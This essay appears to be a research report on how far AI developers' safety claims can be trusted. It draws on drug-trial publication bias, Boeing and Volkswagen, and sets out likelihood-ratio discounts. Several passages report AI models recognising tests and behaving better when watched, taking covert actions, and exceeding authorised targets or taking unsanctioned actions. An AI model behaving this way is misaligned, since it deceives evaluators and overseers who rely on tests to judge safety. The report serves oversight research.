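The Cruise reports resemble Merck's article on Vioxx, which left out three heart attacks. Their description of the first impact could be accurate and still mislead regulators about the crash. Cruise made driverless cars, not general-purpose models, so the case is closer to the car industry than to OpenAI or Anthropic. But like a frontier developer, Cruise held nearly all the data on how its system had behaved.

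### Findings that developers published against their own interest

Developers also publish things they could have kept quiet. In its announcement of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports that the model's written reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. The admission is awkward because monitoring that reasoning is one way OpenAI looks for bad behaviour. The same page shows Astra scoring below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on a broad index of ability (61.2 against 65.7) and a hard general-knowledge exam (57.2% against 65.0%).

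OpenAI also cast doubt on one of its own headline results. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that its models might have seen those flaws in training, so it built a second version from flaws found in the previous three months. Astra scored 39% on that version. The new flaws may simply be harder to exploit, but readers who saw only the 100% score would have had no reason to suspect that training on the flaws might have raised it.

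Readers can sometimes correct a score using what the developer discloses. In 2025 OpenAI reported that GPT-5 had solved 74.9% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software bugs, but said it had left out 23 problems that wouldn't run on its systems. Counting all 23 as failures would lower the score to 71.5%. Anthropic had claimed 74.5% for Claude Opus 4.1 two days earlier, so the omission could have decided which company appeared to be ahead. OpenAI listed the 23 problems by name, which is more than many drug companies did for their missing trials.

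Admissions like these are evidence that developers don't simply hide every bad result. The evidence is stronger when an admission could do the developer more harm. OpenAI disclosed that GPT-5.6 Sol had gone beyond its authorised target in 48% of runs on one test, but it did this while announcing that its newer model, Astra, had a rate of zero. The older model's bad result makes Astra look better, and a perfect score on one internal test doesn't show how Astra will behave elsewhere. Disclosures about dangerous abilities are also ambiguous, because customers may take a warning that a model is very good at hacking as a sign that it is powerful. The admission about monitoring is more convincing because it has no obvious commercial benefit.

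### What a proper sample would need

Like the scandals in other industries, these comparisons can't show how often companies' reports are unreliable, because people noticed most of them when the numbers didn't match.

To estimate how often developers' claims are accurate, researchers would have to list a set of claims, such as every numerical result in every frontier developer's system cards for one year. They would then have to pick claims to check at random, before anyone knew which would hold up, as Gujarat's colleges did when choosing which readings to repeat. They would also have to decide in advance how big a difference counts as a disagreement, and publish the checks that found nothing wrong.

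To check each claim, the evaluator would need the same version of the model, with the same harness and computing budget, and would ideally run a second test at the settings customers get. The o3 and Astra cases show how much the result depends on these choices. Without access to the original version, the evaluator couldn't tell whether the report was false or the product had changed.

The evaluator would also have to be free to publish whatever it found. For example, xAI paid for Epoch's tests of Grok 4, but Epoch signed no confidentiality agreement and published the scores, including 2% on FrontierMath's hardest problems.

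If 20 of 100 randomly chosen claims failed, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate would be about 13% to 29%. The real uncertainty would be larger, because the claims would come from perhaps ten companies, and each company's habits would affect all of its claims. The sample would also miss tests that developers ran but didn't report, which only pre-registration could reveal.

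## Which features of the three industries carry over to frontier AI

Nobody has checked a random sample of AI developers' claims, so readers deciding how far to trust them have to start from industries where researchers have checked companies' claims. The comparison works only if the conditions that made drug, aircraft and car makers' reports unreliable also hold for AI. Most do, and AI lacks several of the safeguards that limited the damage in those industries. But outsiders can test a released model far more cheaply than a drug or an airliner.

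### What AI developers share with the older industries

An AI developer profits from a good safety result much as a drug company does. Anthropic is preparing to list its shares, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), and a finding that its models were out of control would presumably put off investors. In drug trials the bias seemed to grow with the money at stake, which supports applying the same discount to AI developers' claims that a model is well behaved. It is less clear whether the discount should apply to claims about dangerous abilities, because a warning can also attract customers.

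Developers also run their own tests and usually write them. This gives them more freedom than carmakers, which had to pass a test the regulator designed, or drug companies, which must show the FDA their plan first. A developer that writes an easy test can pass it honestly, so claims such as "the model could not help with a cyberattack" should be discounted more heavily. Keeping test questions secret may help only partly. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulated a market of AI companies, customers and regulators. Hiding the questions narrowed the gap between models' scores and users' satisfaction on most benchmarks but widened it on a few. The companies were invented, so the result is only a hypothesis about real ones.

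An AI developer holds the raw data, including any failed tests, as Boeing and the drug companies did, and outsiders can't demand to see it.

Finally, the product can change after the assessment. Boeing made MCAS much stronger and did not update the affected certification plans. AI systems change more often, and Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. They recommend that each audit state its assumptions and expire automatically when any of them stops being true. Without such a rule, readers should trust a system card less the older it is.

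### Safeguards that AI mostly lacks

When drug companies had to file every trial with the FDA, they reported the failures there but left many of them out of the journals. AI developers don't have to file every test result with anyone or register a test before running it, and registration seems to have reduced bias in drug trials. Without these duties, a reader can't tell whether a good result came from the only test or was the best of ten, which is a strong reason to discount AI developers' reports more heavily.

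Outside evaluators have begun to do something like clinical trial registration. In November 2026 Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, announced a project at OpenAI in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Apollo named four questions in advance, including whether training rewards models for undermining their own safeguards, and has promised to say which questions it could not answer. Readers will therefore notice if one is dropped. But the list does not cover OpenAI's own tests.

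AI also lacks agreed measures of harm. Regulators can test whether a diesel car emits more than 0.07 grams of NOx per mile, but they haven't agreed on which AI harms to count. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reports that California's law uses the terms "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incident", which have no direct counterpart in the EU's rules. It also reports that the UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by AI agents across ten evaluation runs. Another laboratory might have used a different definition and counted ten or thirty. A developer that can choose its own measure can easily make a result look better, so this feature also increases the discount.

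The older industries eventually got data from use. Crashes exposed the flaws in MCAS, and exhaust readings exposed Volkswagen's cheating. The AI Incident Database, which volunteers compile largely from news reports, recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up 55% from 233 in 2024. But AI use and press attention also grew, and there is no equivalent of the number of flights from which to calculate an incident rate. AI failures can also be harder to notice than a passenger jet crash. A model that helps somebody plan an attack, or writes subtly bad code, may never come to anyone's attention.

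Reports of near misses would help, since near misses are more common than disasters. Aviation has had a confidential system for reporting them since 1976. Neither California's law nor the EU's requires AI developers to report them, and neither has a way to combine several small related incidents into one reportable incident. Some information will come out in court instead. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and the state's attorney general described 80 incidents as showing a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. These are allegations, but a lawsuit can force a company to hand over documents, which is how the public learned most of what it knows about Volkswagen.

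### How far the law fills the gaps

Three laws now cover the largest developers, or will soon.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force for frontier models | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Must the developer test its models? | Yes | It must follow its own published framework | It must follow its own published framework |
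| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | Depends on severity | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Can officials demand access to the model? | Yes | No general power | No general power |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

The EU goes furthest. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations and fine developers. Companies that have signed the code of practice also send its AI Office a safety report on each new model, and these reports are the closest thing AI has to the FDA's files. But the company chooses most of the tests in its report, and nobody has yet compared the reports with the companies' public statements. The Commission may also not use its powers, as the policy analyst Anton Leicht, cited by Schwab and colleagues,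 thinks that enforcing the AI Act against frontier developers is politically fragile.

California's law does more to punish false claims than to test whether claims are true. It forbids large developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Volkswagen's signed applications similarly let prosecutors act later but did not help regulators at the time. A fine of $1 million is also small for these companies, since the law's main duties apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million.

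Companies can meet several of these laws with one document of their own. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* serves as its published framework in California and also covers its commitments under the EU's code. This is efficient, but it means regulators read mostly the company's own account of its procedures.

Few other countries offer a check on developers. Schwab and colleagues mapped the rules in 20 jurisdictions that have no frontier developer, including the EU. None outside the EU legally requires developers to evaluate their models. Only 22% of the relevant provisions were in binding law, and almost none of the official bodies that evaluate models had the power to act on their findings.

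In the White House accord of September 2026, which has no legal force, Anthropic, OpenAI and other large companies promised to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. OpenAI says its new programme of outside assessors helps it keep that promise. The accord leaves each company to choose its own auditor, as factories in Gujarat did.

None of these measures requires a developer to list its tests before running them, so the law has hardly changed how much readers should discount safety reports for selective reporting. It has probably reduced how much they should discount them for outright lies, especially in Europe.

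### Cheap tests of released models

A late-stage drug trial costs about $35 million on average, and the West Virginia team's study of three diesel cars cost about $69,000. Testing a released AI model can cost very little. If each request costs two or three cents, the 4,600 requests needed for good evidence against a failure rate of one in 1,000 would cost about $100 to $140, plus the work of grading the answers. For a failure rate of one in a million, 4.6 million requests would cost about $115,000, less than 1% of the average drug trial's cost.

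Outsiders can rerun a released model's tests, so a developer that publishes a false score can expect someone to catch it quickly. This happened with Llama 4, when the downloadable version ranked 30 places below the one Meta had promoted. Drug companies were also more candid with the FDA, which could check their claims, so readers can apply a smaller discount to scores that outsiders can rerun.

But outsiders can only test what customers get. Developers put filters on released models to block dangerous requests, so if a model refuses to help with a bioweapon, an outsider can't tell whether it lacks the knowledge or the filter stopped it. The difference matters if the filter fails or a thief steals the model. Probing the filters may also break the company's terms of use, and Brundage and colleagues want governments and developers to protect researchers who do it in good faith.

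### Models that recognise a test

Engineers had to write Volkswagen's defeat device and supervisors had to approve it, which left documents and witnesses. An AI model can learn to recognise tests without anybody intending it, because tests often look artificial and its training data includes a great deal about how researchers test models. There would then be no scheme for an employee to reveal, and the company might believe its own report.

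Models were already fairly good at telling tests from ordinary use in 2025. Joe Needham and colleagues gave several models records of conversations, some from tests and some from ordinary use. Shown one of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would pick out the test about 83% of the time, and people would do so about 92% of the time. Newer models are probably better. Picking out a test when asked is different from noticing one unprompted and acting on it, so the 83% does not show how often a model's behaviour on a safety test is misleading.

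There is some evidence that models behave differently when they recognise a test. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research trained OpenAI's o3 model to stop taking covert actions, such as hiding information from its user. The rate of such actions on their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained model also reasoned more often about being tested, and the researchers found that this made it behave better. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from recognising the tests, and the trained model may take covert actions more often in ordinary use than the 0.4% suggests.

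A safety test provides much weaker evidence if the model sometimes recognises that it is being tested. Suppose that a tester's methods expose an unsafe model nine times in ten, and that a safe model always passes. A pass is then ten times as likely from a safe model as from an unsafe one, which makes it strong evidence of safety. If the unsafe model recognises the test half the time and behaves well whenever it does, it will pass 55% of the time, and that ratio falls to 1.8. Even a tester who always exposed the unsafe model when it didn't recognise the test could raise the ratio only to 2, so claims that a model behaves well deserve less trust than claims about what it can do.

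The remedy for diesel cars was to measure their emissions on the road. The equivalent for AI is to examine what models do in real work, and the new evaluators have started to plan this. Apollo Research will look for models that undermined their safeguards while OpenAI's staff were using them. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR will examine OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. Models may behave more naturally in these settings than in a test, but they may also notice that someone is monitoring them and behave better as a result.

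### Models that never leave the company

An AI model can do harm before its release, because developers use their newest models to write code and run experiments. A car that is never sold does little harm, so it matters less that motorists can't measure it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that tests of the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo would like to do more embedded evaluation itself, but the facts of the attack support this argument.

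In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI voluntarily let METR examine their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). California requires large developers to send state officials regular summaries of their own assessments of the catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, but these summaries are also self-reports.

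Readers therefore have little except the company's word about internal models, and should discount it more heavily than a claim about a released model. This can remain true even when outside evaluators have access. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, by the non-profit research laboratory Transluce, describes such a case. Transluce will have access to at least one internal model, but its agreement with OpenAI prevents it from publishing any results about internal-only models. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full report.

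### Embedded evaluators and Boeing's representatives

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators lasting access to the company similar to an employee's. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI a few hours later. These evaluators would work inside the company, like the Boeing employees who approved parts of the 737 MAX for the FAA, but the two groups differ in almost every other important respect.

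| | Boeing's representatives on the MAX | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer | Boeing | METR | Transluce |
| Who chose them | Boeing | Anthropic | OpenAI, which also approves each person |
| Who can remove them | Boeing, or the FAA by withdrawing their authority | Anthropic, by ending access | OpenAI, by ending access |
| Whom they report to | The FAA, mostly through Boeing managers | The public | The public and a board committee |
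| Can they refuse approval? | Yes, on the FAA's behalf | No | No |
| What the company can keep secret | Nearly everything | Narrow categories of information | Confidential information and results on internal-only models |

Boeing's representatives had legal power but little independence. The evaluators are more independent but can't stop a model's release. Unlike Boeing's representatives, they can tell the public what they find, so they may do more to expose misleading reports than to prevent unsafe products.

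Anthropic's arrangement with METR is the more generous of the two. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the arrangement is meant to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of a company's systems and the company's own. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR staff have company computers, desks and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, except to customer data, legal advice and the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings. It can require redactions, but METR can object to them in public. Anthropic's other evaluators are in more limited tiers, and those in the lowest tier need its approval to publish.

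Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic withholds the models' design partly because the evaluators may also work for other companies. This fear is reasonable, but it gives the company a reason to restrict what evaluators see when they know several developers, even though these evaluators can compare developers and are less dependent on any one of them.

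OpenAI's programme falls short of Altman's promise. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks and OpenAI decides on every request for more access, though Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months. They can't publish what employees tell them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently, but they may say when OpenAI declines to confirm something.

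Access to employees is a particular worry because Boeing's managers stood between the representatives and the FAA. *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Boise State Public Radio, 2026) reports that if an OpenAI employee whom the company has not approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, complained that no evaluator can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that evaluators can ask to speak to other staff.

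Staff may also be afraid to talk. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were really fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. OpenAI disputed this, and outsiders can't tell who is right. But even if the company was justified, its remaining staff may now hesitate to speak to an evaluator. Some of Boeing's representatives were also afraid to report pressure.

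Evaluators differ in whether the AI companies they assess pay them. Transluce takes no money from OpenAI, which covers only its computing, equipment and office space. METR took no money from Anthropic for an assessment it did between August and October 2026, though it had free use of the company's models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic pays Accenture, which leads another assessment there through its AI business Faculty. Accenture also runs a joint business group with Anthropic, and a group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports.

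Accenture's position is closest to that of Gujarat's auditors, who reported far more passes when the factory paid them. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic agrees this isn't ideal and would prefer pooled or government funding. Even unpaid evaluators depend on the developer for access, which gives them a reason to be tactful, though probably a weaker one than a fee.

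### How the public and private versions differed

METR's review of one of Anthropic's risk reports shows how a company's public safety report can differ from the fuller private version. The public report, published in August 2026, said that AI was speeding up the company's research significantly "but not yet by a factor of 2", according to Brinsa (2026) in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. In the private version, which METR read, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of the company's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative.

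Anthropic's public statement may well have been true, but it left out how close the figure was to the threshold and how unsure the company was, which made the threshold look further away. This resembles the press releases about FDA rejections, which were mostly accurate but mentioned few of the agency's objections. Anthropic's case is much milder because the company had published the main conclusion and given the full version to an outsider who could object.

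In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR, an outside reviewer with deep access, agreed with the main safety claim, that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it questioned a supporting claim, because it thought the models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. This is only one report, and Anthropic invited the review, so it can't show how accurate developers' reports usually are.

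Readers can't verify METR's reasoning either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check but thought the company was right to make them.

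The redactions are still much better than an unpublished drug trial, because METR was allowed to say that they exist and which conclusions depend on them. But readers can't infer bad news from them, because a company with good news would also want to keep technical details from its competitors.

The amount of work was also small. METR used the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for 11 weeks, or about half a year of one person's time, and held about 15 interviews. An FDA team spends six to ten months on one drug. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, the security specialist Jacob Krell says that six people can't audit a frontier laboratory because they would spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. The FAA's office for Boeing also had too few people for its workload.

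### The dispute over the comparisons

Brundage and colleagues use the record of other industries to argue for independent audits of whole companies, including how they use their models internally. They propose four levels of assurance, from audits that rely heavily on the company's own information to audits that could rule out serious deception. The best current practice reaches only the first level, and they want the leading developers to reach the second soon. They also want an official body to supervise the auditors, as one has done for American accounting firms since the Enron scandal. Several contributors to the paper work for Apollo Research, METR or Transluce, which would get more work if developers followed this advice.

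Developers describe outside assessment more modestly. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded, sees it as a complement to internal testing. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) similarly says that such assessments confirm or add evidence to a developer's safety claims. This makes sense if the main danger is honest error, since the developer knows its model best and a second team may notice what the first one missed. It makes less sense if the danger is selective reporting, because a company that chooses which claims outsiders may test can steer them away from the weak ones. Boeing's records contain both honest error and selective reporting, so the MAX only partly supports either view.

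Other critics think the comparisons flatter the AI companies. Amodei cited bank supervisors, who work inside large banks, as a precedent for embedded evaluators. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, replies that a bank can't remove its supervisors, whereas Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. He adds that METR is too small and too close to the industry, since METR has said that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Anthropic admits that the parallel with banks is imperfect. Gyges is right about legal power, but METR's criticism of the August risk report shows that an evaluator without it can still publish an unwelcome finding.

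The drug comparison can also make AI developers' reports look more reliable than they are. Turner's and Oostrom's figures come from companies that needed a regulator's approval, faced inspections and had to submit their failed trials. An AI developer faces few of those constraints, so its reports might be less reliable than a drug company's journal articles even if its staff are just as honest.

The comparison may also be too harsh on AI developers. The older trials in Turner's study date from a time when outsiders had no practical way to rerun a company's work, whereas thousands of people start testing a new AI model on the day of its release. Leading developers have also let critics read internal documents, which drug companies in the 1990s rarely did. These differences matter most for the performance of released models, and little for models that only the company can use or for behaviour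 that a model might hide during a test.

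## How to turn the record into a discount on an AI developer's claim

Suppose a developer reports in a system card that its new model is below its threshold for dangerous hacking ability. The developer tested a version without safety filters, which outsiders can't get, so nobody else can repeat the test. A sensible discount would leave a reader somewhere between the estimate they had before reading the claim and certainty that the model is below the threshold, and the drug companies' record gives a rough idea of where.

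The comparisons between journal articles and the FDA's files are the best place to start, because they show what companies published about their failures as well as their successes, and both are needed to calculate a likelihood ratio.

### Likelihood ratios from the antidepressant trials

Turner and colleagues found that companies published 97% of the successful trials of older antidepressants as successes (37 of 38), and 31% of the others (11 of 36). A successful trial was therefore about 3.2 times as likely as one of the others to be published as a success. For the newer drugs, the counts were 15 of 15 and 2 of 15, a ratio of 7.5.

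A prior of 50% means odds of 1:1. Multiplying by 3.2 gives odds of 3.2:1, or a probability of 76%, and multiplying by 7.5 gives 88%. With a prior of 90%, or odds of 9:1, the same multiplications give 97% and 99%.

| Likelihood ratio | Starting from 20% | Starting from 50% | Starting from 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 50% | 90% |
| 1.5 | 27% | 60% | 93% |
| 2 | 33% | 67% | 95% |
| 3.2 | 44% | 76% | 97% |
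| 5 | 56% | 83% | 98% |
| 7.5 | 65% | 88% | 99% |
| 10 | 71% | 91% | 99% |
| 20 | 83% | 95% | 99% |

The figures in the right-hand column should be judged by the chance of danger that remains. For a reader who starts 90% sure that a model is safe, a ratio of 3.2 cuts that chance from 10% to 3.4%, and a ratio of 7.5 cuts it to 1.5%. Whether either is low enough depends on how bad a mistake would be. Under Kaur's rule, if releasing a dangerous model would be 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, release makes sense only when the odds of danger are below 1 to 100. A reader starting at 90% would then need a ratio of about 11, and one starting at 50% would need 100. A drug company's claim would not be enough from either starting point, even at the newer rate of candour.

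### Choosing the prior

The prior often matters more than the ratio. With a ratio of 3.2, a reader who gave the model a 20% chance of being safe before reading the system card would still think it was probably dangerous afterward.

A reader can set the prior by looking at the previous model and at the new model's scores on related tests run by outsiders. If the previous model was far below the threshold and the new one is only slightly better at ordinary programming, a prior of 90% may be fair. If the previous model was only just below it, 50% or less is more reasonable. The developer's earlier system cards are also self-reports, so a reader who relies on them needs to discount them too.

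Applying the ratio again for each favourable result is valid only if each misleading report would arise independently of the others. If a system card lists ten tests that the model passed, multiplying ten ratios of 3.2 gives more than 100,000. But Turner and colleagues point out that drug companies often have a publication strategy, so a company's decisions about its trials are probably linked. A developer that reports one result misleadingly may do the same with all ten, and in that case the ten together are little stronger as evidence than one.

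### When the system card leaves a test out

Missing results can be stronger evidence than published ones. Among the older antidepressants, companies failed to publish 1 of the 38 successful trials and 22 of the 36 others, a likelihood ratio of about 0.04. A reader who thought a trial had a 50% chance of having succeeded should have lowered that to about 4% on learning that it had gone unpublished. A reader who started at 90% should have lowered it to about 28%.

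The 0.04 ratio depends heavily on the single unpublished success. If there had been two, it would have been 0.09. The calculation doesn't work for the newer drugs. Companies published all 15 successes and left out 6 of the 15 other trials, so the ratio is zero. That would mean an unpublished trial had certainly failed, and 15 successes are too few to support that conclusion.

A reader of a system card also has to guess whether the developer ran a test at all. If there is a 50% chance that it did, the test's absence from the card has a likelihood ratio of about 0.64 and lowers the reader's confidence from 50% to 39%. If the chance is 90%, perhaps because the developer reported the same test for its last three models, the ratio is 0.19 and the reader's confidence falls to 16% instead. So a test that disappears from a developer's system cards deserves more suspicion than one that never appeared.

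These figures assume that AI developers withhold bad results about as often as drug companies did before trial registration. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases* found that companies had published all 25 of the antidepressant trials in its sample that finished in 2004 or later, including nine that failed. All the unpublished failures finished before 2004. AI tests have no such registration, so the older trials are probably the better guide, though developers may also drop a test for reasons unrelated to its result, such as the test having become too easy for newer models.

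### How much the choice of drugs changes the answer

The two antidepressant ratios come from small samples, and other researchers' counts give different ratios. The table includes a second team's count of the antidepressant trials and a study of schizophrenia drugs, *Publication Bias in Antipsychotic Trials* (Turner, Knoepflmacher and Shapley, 2012). The intervals are too narrow because they treat each trial as independent.

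| Trials | Successes published as successes | Other trials published as successes | Ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older antidepressants | 37 of 38 | 11 of 36 | 3.2 | 1.9 to 5.2 |
| Newer antidepressants | 15 of 15 | 2 of 15 | 7.5 | 2.1 to 27 |
| Antidepressants, pooled | 52 of 53 | 10 of 52 | 5.1 | 2.9 to 8.9 |
| Pooled, counting misleading abstracts | 52 of 53 | 15 of 52 | 3.4 | 2.2 to 5.2 |
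| Antipsychotics | 15 of 16 | 5 of 8 | 1.5 | 0.9 to 2.6 |

Companies recast two failed trials of the newer antidepressants, which gives a ratio of 7.5. The ratio would be 15 if they had recast one and 5 if they had recast three. Both trials appeared in a single article, so the ratio may depend on one decision by one company. Its interval overlaps with the interval for the older drugs, so the counts alone don't prove that companies became more candid about failures they published.

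The pooled rows also depend on judgement. The pool contains all 74 of the older trials but has only ten recast failures in total, while Turner and colleagues counted 11 among the older trials alone, presumably because the two teams drew the line in different places. Besides the five articles with misleading abstracts, another five had milder spin, such as a remark that patients on the drug did somewhat better than those on placebo. Counting all of these reduces the ratio to about 2.6. Readers of AI news usually see the equivalent of the abstract, so one of the lower ratios is probably right for a headline.

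The ratio was 1.5, so an article claiming that an antipsychotic worked was very weak evidence that it did, and a ratio that small could be due to chance. The articles reported every published trial as a success. But the ratio depends on how two trials are classified. The FDA first judged one trial of iloperidone a success and changed its view after the company's article came out, although the article also left out that the drug did worse than an existing one. The other, a trial of ziprasidone that Pfizer never published, counts as a success because the drug beat placebo, although it did worse than an older drug, haloperidol. Reclassifying both trials raises the ratio to 2.

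Choosing a narrower reference class doesn't help much with these problems. Companies faithfully reported all five failed trials of the two most recently approved antidepressants, which suggests a very high ratio. But with only five failures, the true share that such companies would recast could be as high as about half, so the ratio could be as low as 2. A wider class doesn't help much either. *Reporting bias in medical research* found examples of reporting bias in 40 medical conditions, so the problem isn't peculiar to psychiatry, but its examples came from sources including newspapers and letters to editors, so they can't be used to estimate a rate.

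For a claim that only the developer can test, a likelihood ratio of about 3 seems a fair starting point. The older antidepressants are the closer match, and the counts that allow for slanted abstracts give a similar figure. Anything from 1.5 to 7.5 is defensible. With a prior of 50%, that range puts the probability that the claim is true between 60% and 88%, which is wide but still well short of taking the developer's word.

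### Discounting the size of a claim

Many claims give the size of an improvement. For example, a developer might say that a new safeguard has cut harmful answers from 10% to 4%. A reader can discount such a claim by multiplying the improvement by a shrinkage factor, calculated from past cases by dividing the independent or complete figure by the company's figure.

| Comparison | Calculation | Factor |
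|---|---|---|
| Older antidepressants, FDA's files against journals | 0.31 ÷ 0.41 | 0.76 |
| Newer antidepressants, FDA's files against journals | 0.24 ÷ 0.29 | 0.83 |
| Newer antidepressants, approved doses only | 0.33 ÷ 0.33 | 1.00 |
| Antipsychotics, FDA's files against journals | 0.44 ÷ 0.48 | 0.92 |
| Oostrom, all published trials | 0.35 ÷ 0.52 | 0.67 |
| Oostrom, larger trials given more weight | 0.30 ÷ 0.40 | 0.75 |
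| Oostrom, company-funded against independent trials | 0.41 ÷ 0.57 | 0.72 |

In the example, the claimed fall of six percentage points would become about five with the factor of 0.83 and about four with 0.67.

The factors measure different things. In the FDA comparisons, both figures come from the company's own trials, so the gap reflects only what the company left out or misdescribed. If it tested its drug against too low a dose of a rival, the flaw would affect both figures and cancel out. Oostrom compared trials with different sponsors, so her gap also includes any effect the sponsor had on how the trial was run. Missing trials also explain much of her gap, so multiplying 0.67 by 0.83 would count the same omissions twice. A reader who knows that a developer has reported all its tests might use a factor close to 1 for omission, but would still have to allow for how the tests were designed.

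Oostrom's 0.67 is also approximate. It treats 0.35 as a drug's lead without its maker's sponsorship, but 0.35 is the average over all the trials, and the drug's maker had sponsored just under half of the treatment groups in them. Correcting for that gives roughly 0.6. But the sponsorship effect in trials published after 2005 was only about 0.07, which implies a factor of about 0.83, the same as for the newer antidepressants. The match may be partly luck, but 0.8 looks reasonable for companies that expect others to check their claims, and 0.6 to 0.7 for those that don't.

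Shrinkage is the wrong method for a threshold, because it can never turn a reported pass into a failure. If a developer reports that its model solved 12% of a set of hacking tasks and that the danger threshold is 20%, the margin is eight points. Multiplying that margin by 0.67 leaves about five points and a score of about 15%, which is still a pass. A smaller factor would move the score closer to 20% but never past it. Yet a developer can report a pass when the model failed, as some drug companies did with their trials.

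Antipsychotics show that the two discounts can be very different. Their ratio of 1.5 is the worst in the record, yet their factor of 0.92 is among the best. Companies presented every published trial as a success, so doctors learned little from the word "success". But the companies left out only four of the 24 trials, and the published effect sizes closely matched the FDA's. Even a large discount on size may change few decisions. Oostrom calculated that if every drug's lead had been 0.17 standard deviations smaller, and approval depended directly on that lead, the share of the 30 drugs in her sample that won approval would have fallen only from 77% to 70%, a difference of two drugs.

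### Which record fits which claim

A system card usually mixes several kinds of claim, and one discount won't suit them all.

A benchmark score on a released model resembles a car's official emissions figure. Outsiders can rerun both tests, so the main danger with each is that the result holds only under the test's conditions. A reader can accept the score for the settings the developer used, and wait for an outside result at the settings customers get. Nobody has measured the average gap between the two for AI models. Recent petrol cars emit about 24% more CO2 on the road than their official figures state. That average covers a whole fleet, not just the cars that caused a scandal, and a similar average for AI models would be more useful than another case like o3.

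A result that only the developer can produce, such as a test of a model without its filters or of a model used only internally, resembles a company's drug trial. The ratios and factors above apply most directly to such results.

An AI developer's judgement that the overall risk is low resembles Boeing's safety assessment of MCAS, and the record offers no ratio for judgements of this kind. To calculate one, researchers would have to know how often aircraft makers correctly called an unsafe design unsafe. They know only about designs that makers put forward as safe, because a maker that finds a fatal flaw during design normally fixes it without telling anyone. The share of airliner families that the FAA later grounded can't replace the ratio, because it depends on how good the designs were as well as how candid the makers were.

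Such a judgement is easier to assess in parts. Boeing's classification of MCAS rested partly on simulator tests and partly on an assumption that pilots would respond within four seconds. A reader could have applied a discount to the test results, but would have had to examine the assumption directly. Likewise, an AI developer may call a risk low partly because its model failed some dangerous tasks and partly because the developer believes its filters would stop most attackers. A reader who can't see the reasons for that belief should give it almost no weight, unless someone independent has examined them.

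### From a reported pass to a safe model

The ratio of 3.2 describes how accurately companies reported trial results, taking the FDA's verdict as the truth. For an AI model, what matters is whether the model is dangerous, and a test can get that wrong even when it is run and reported honestly.

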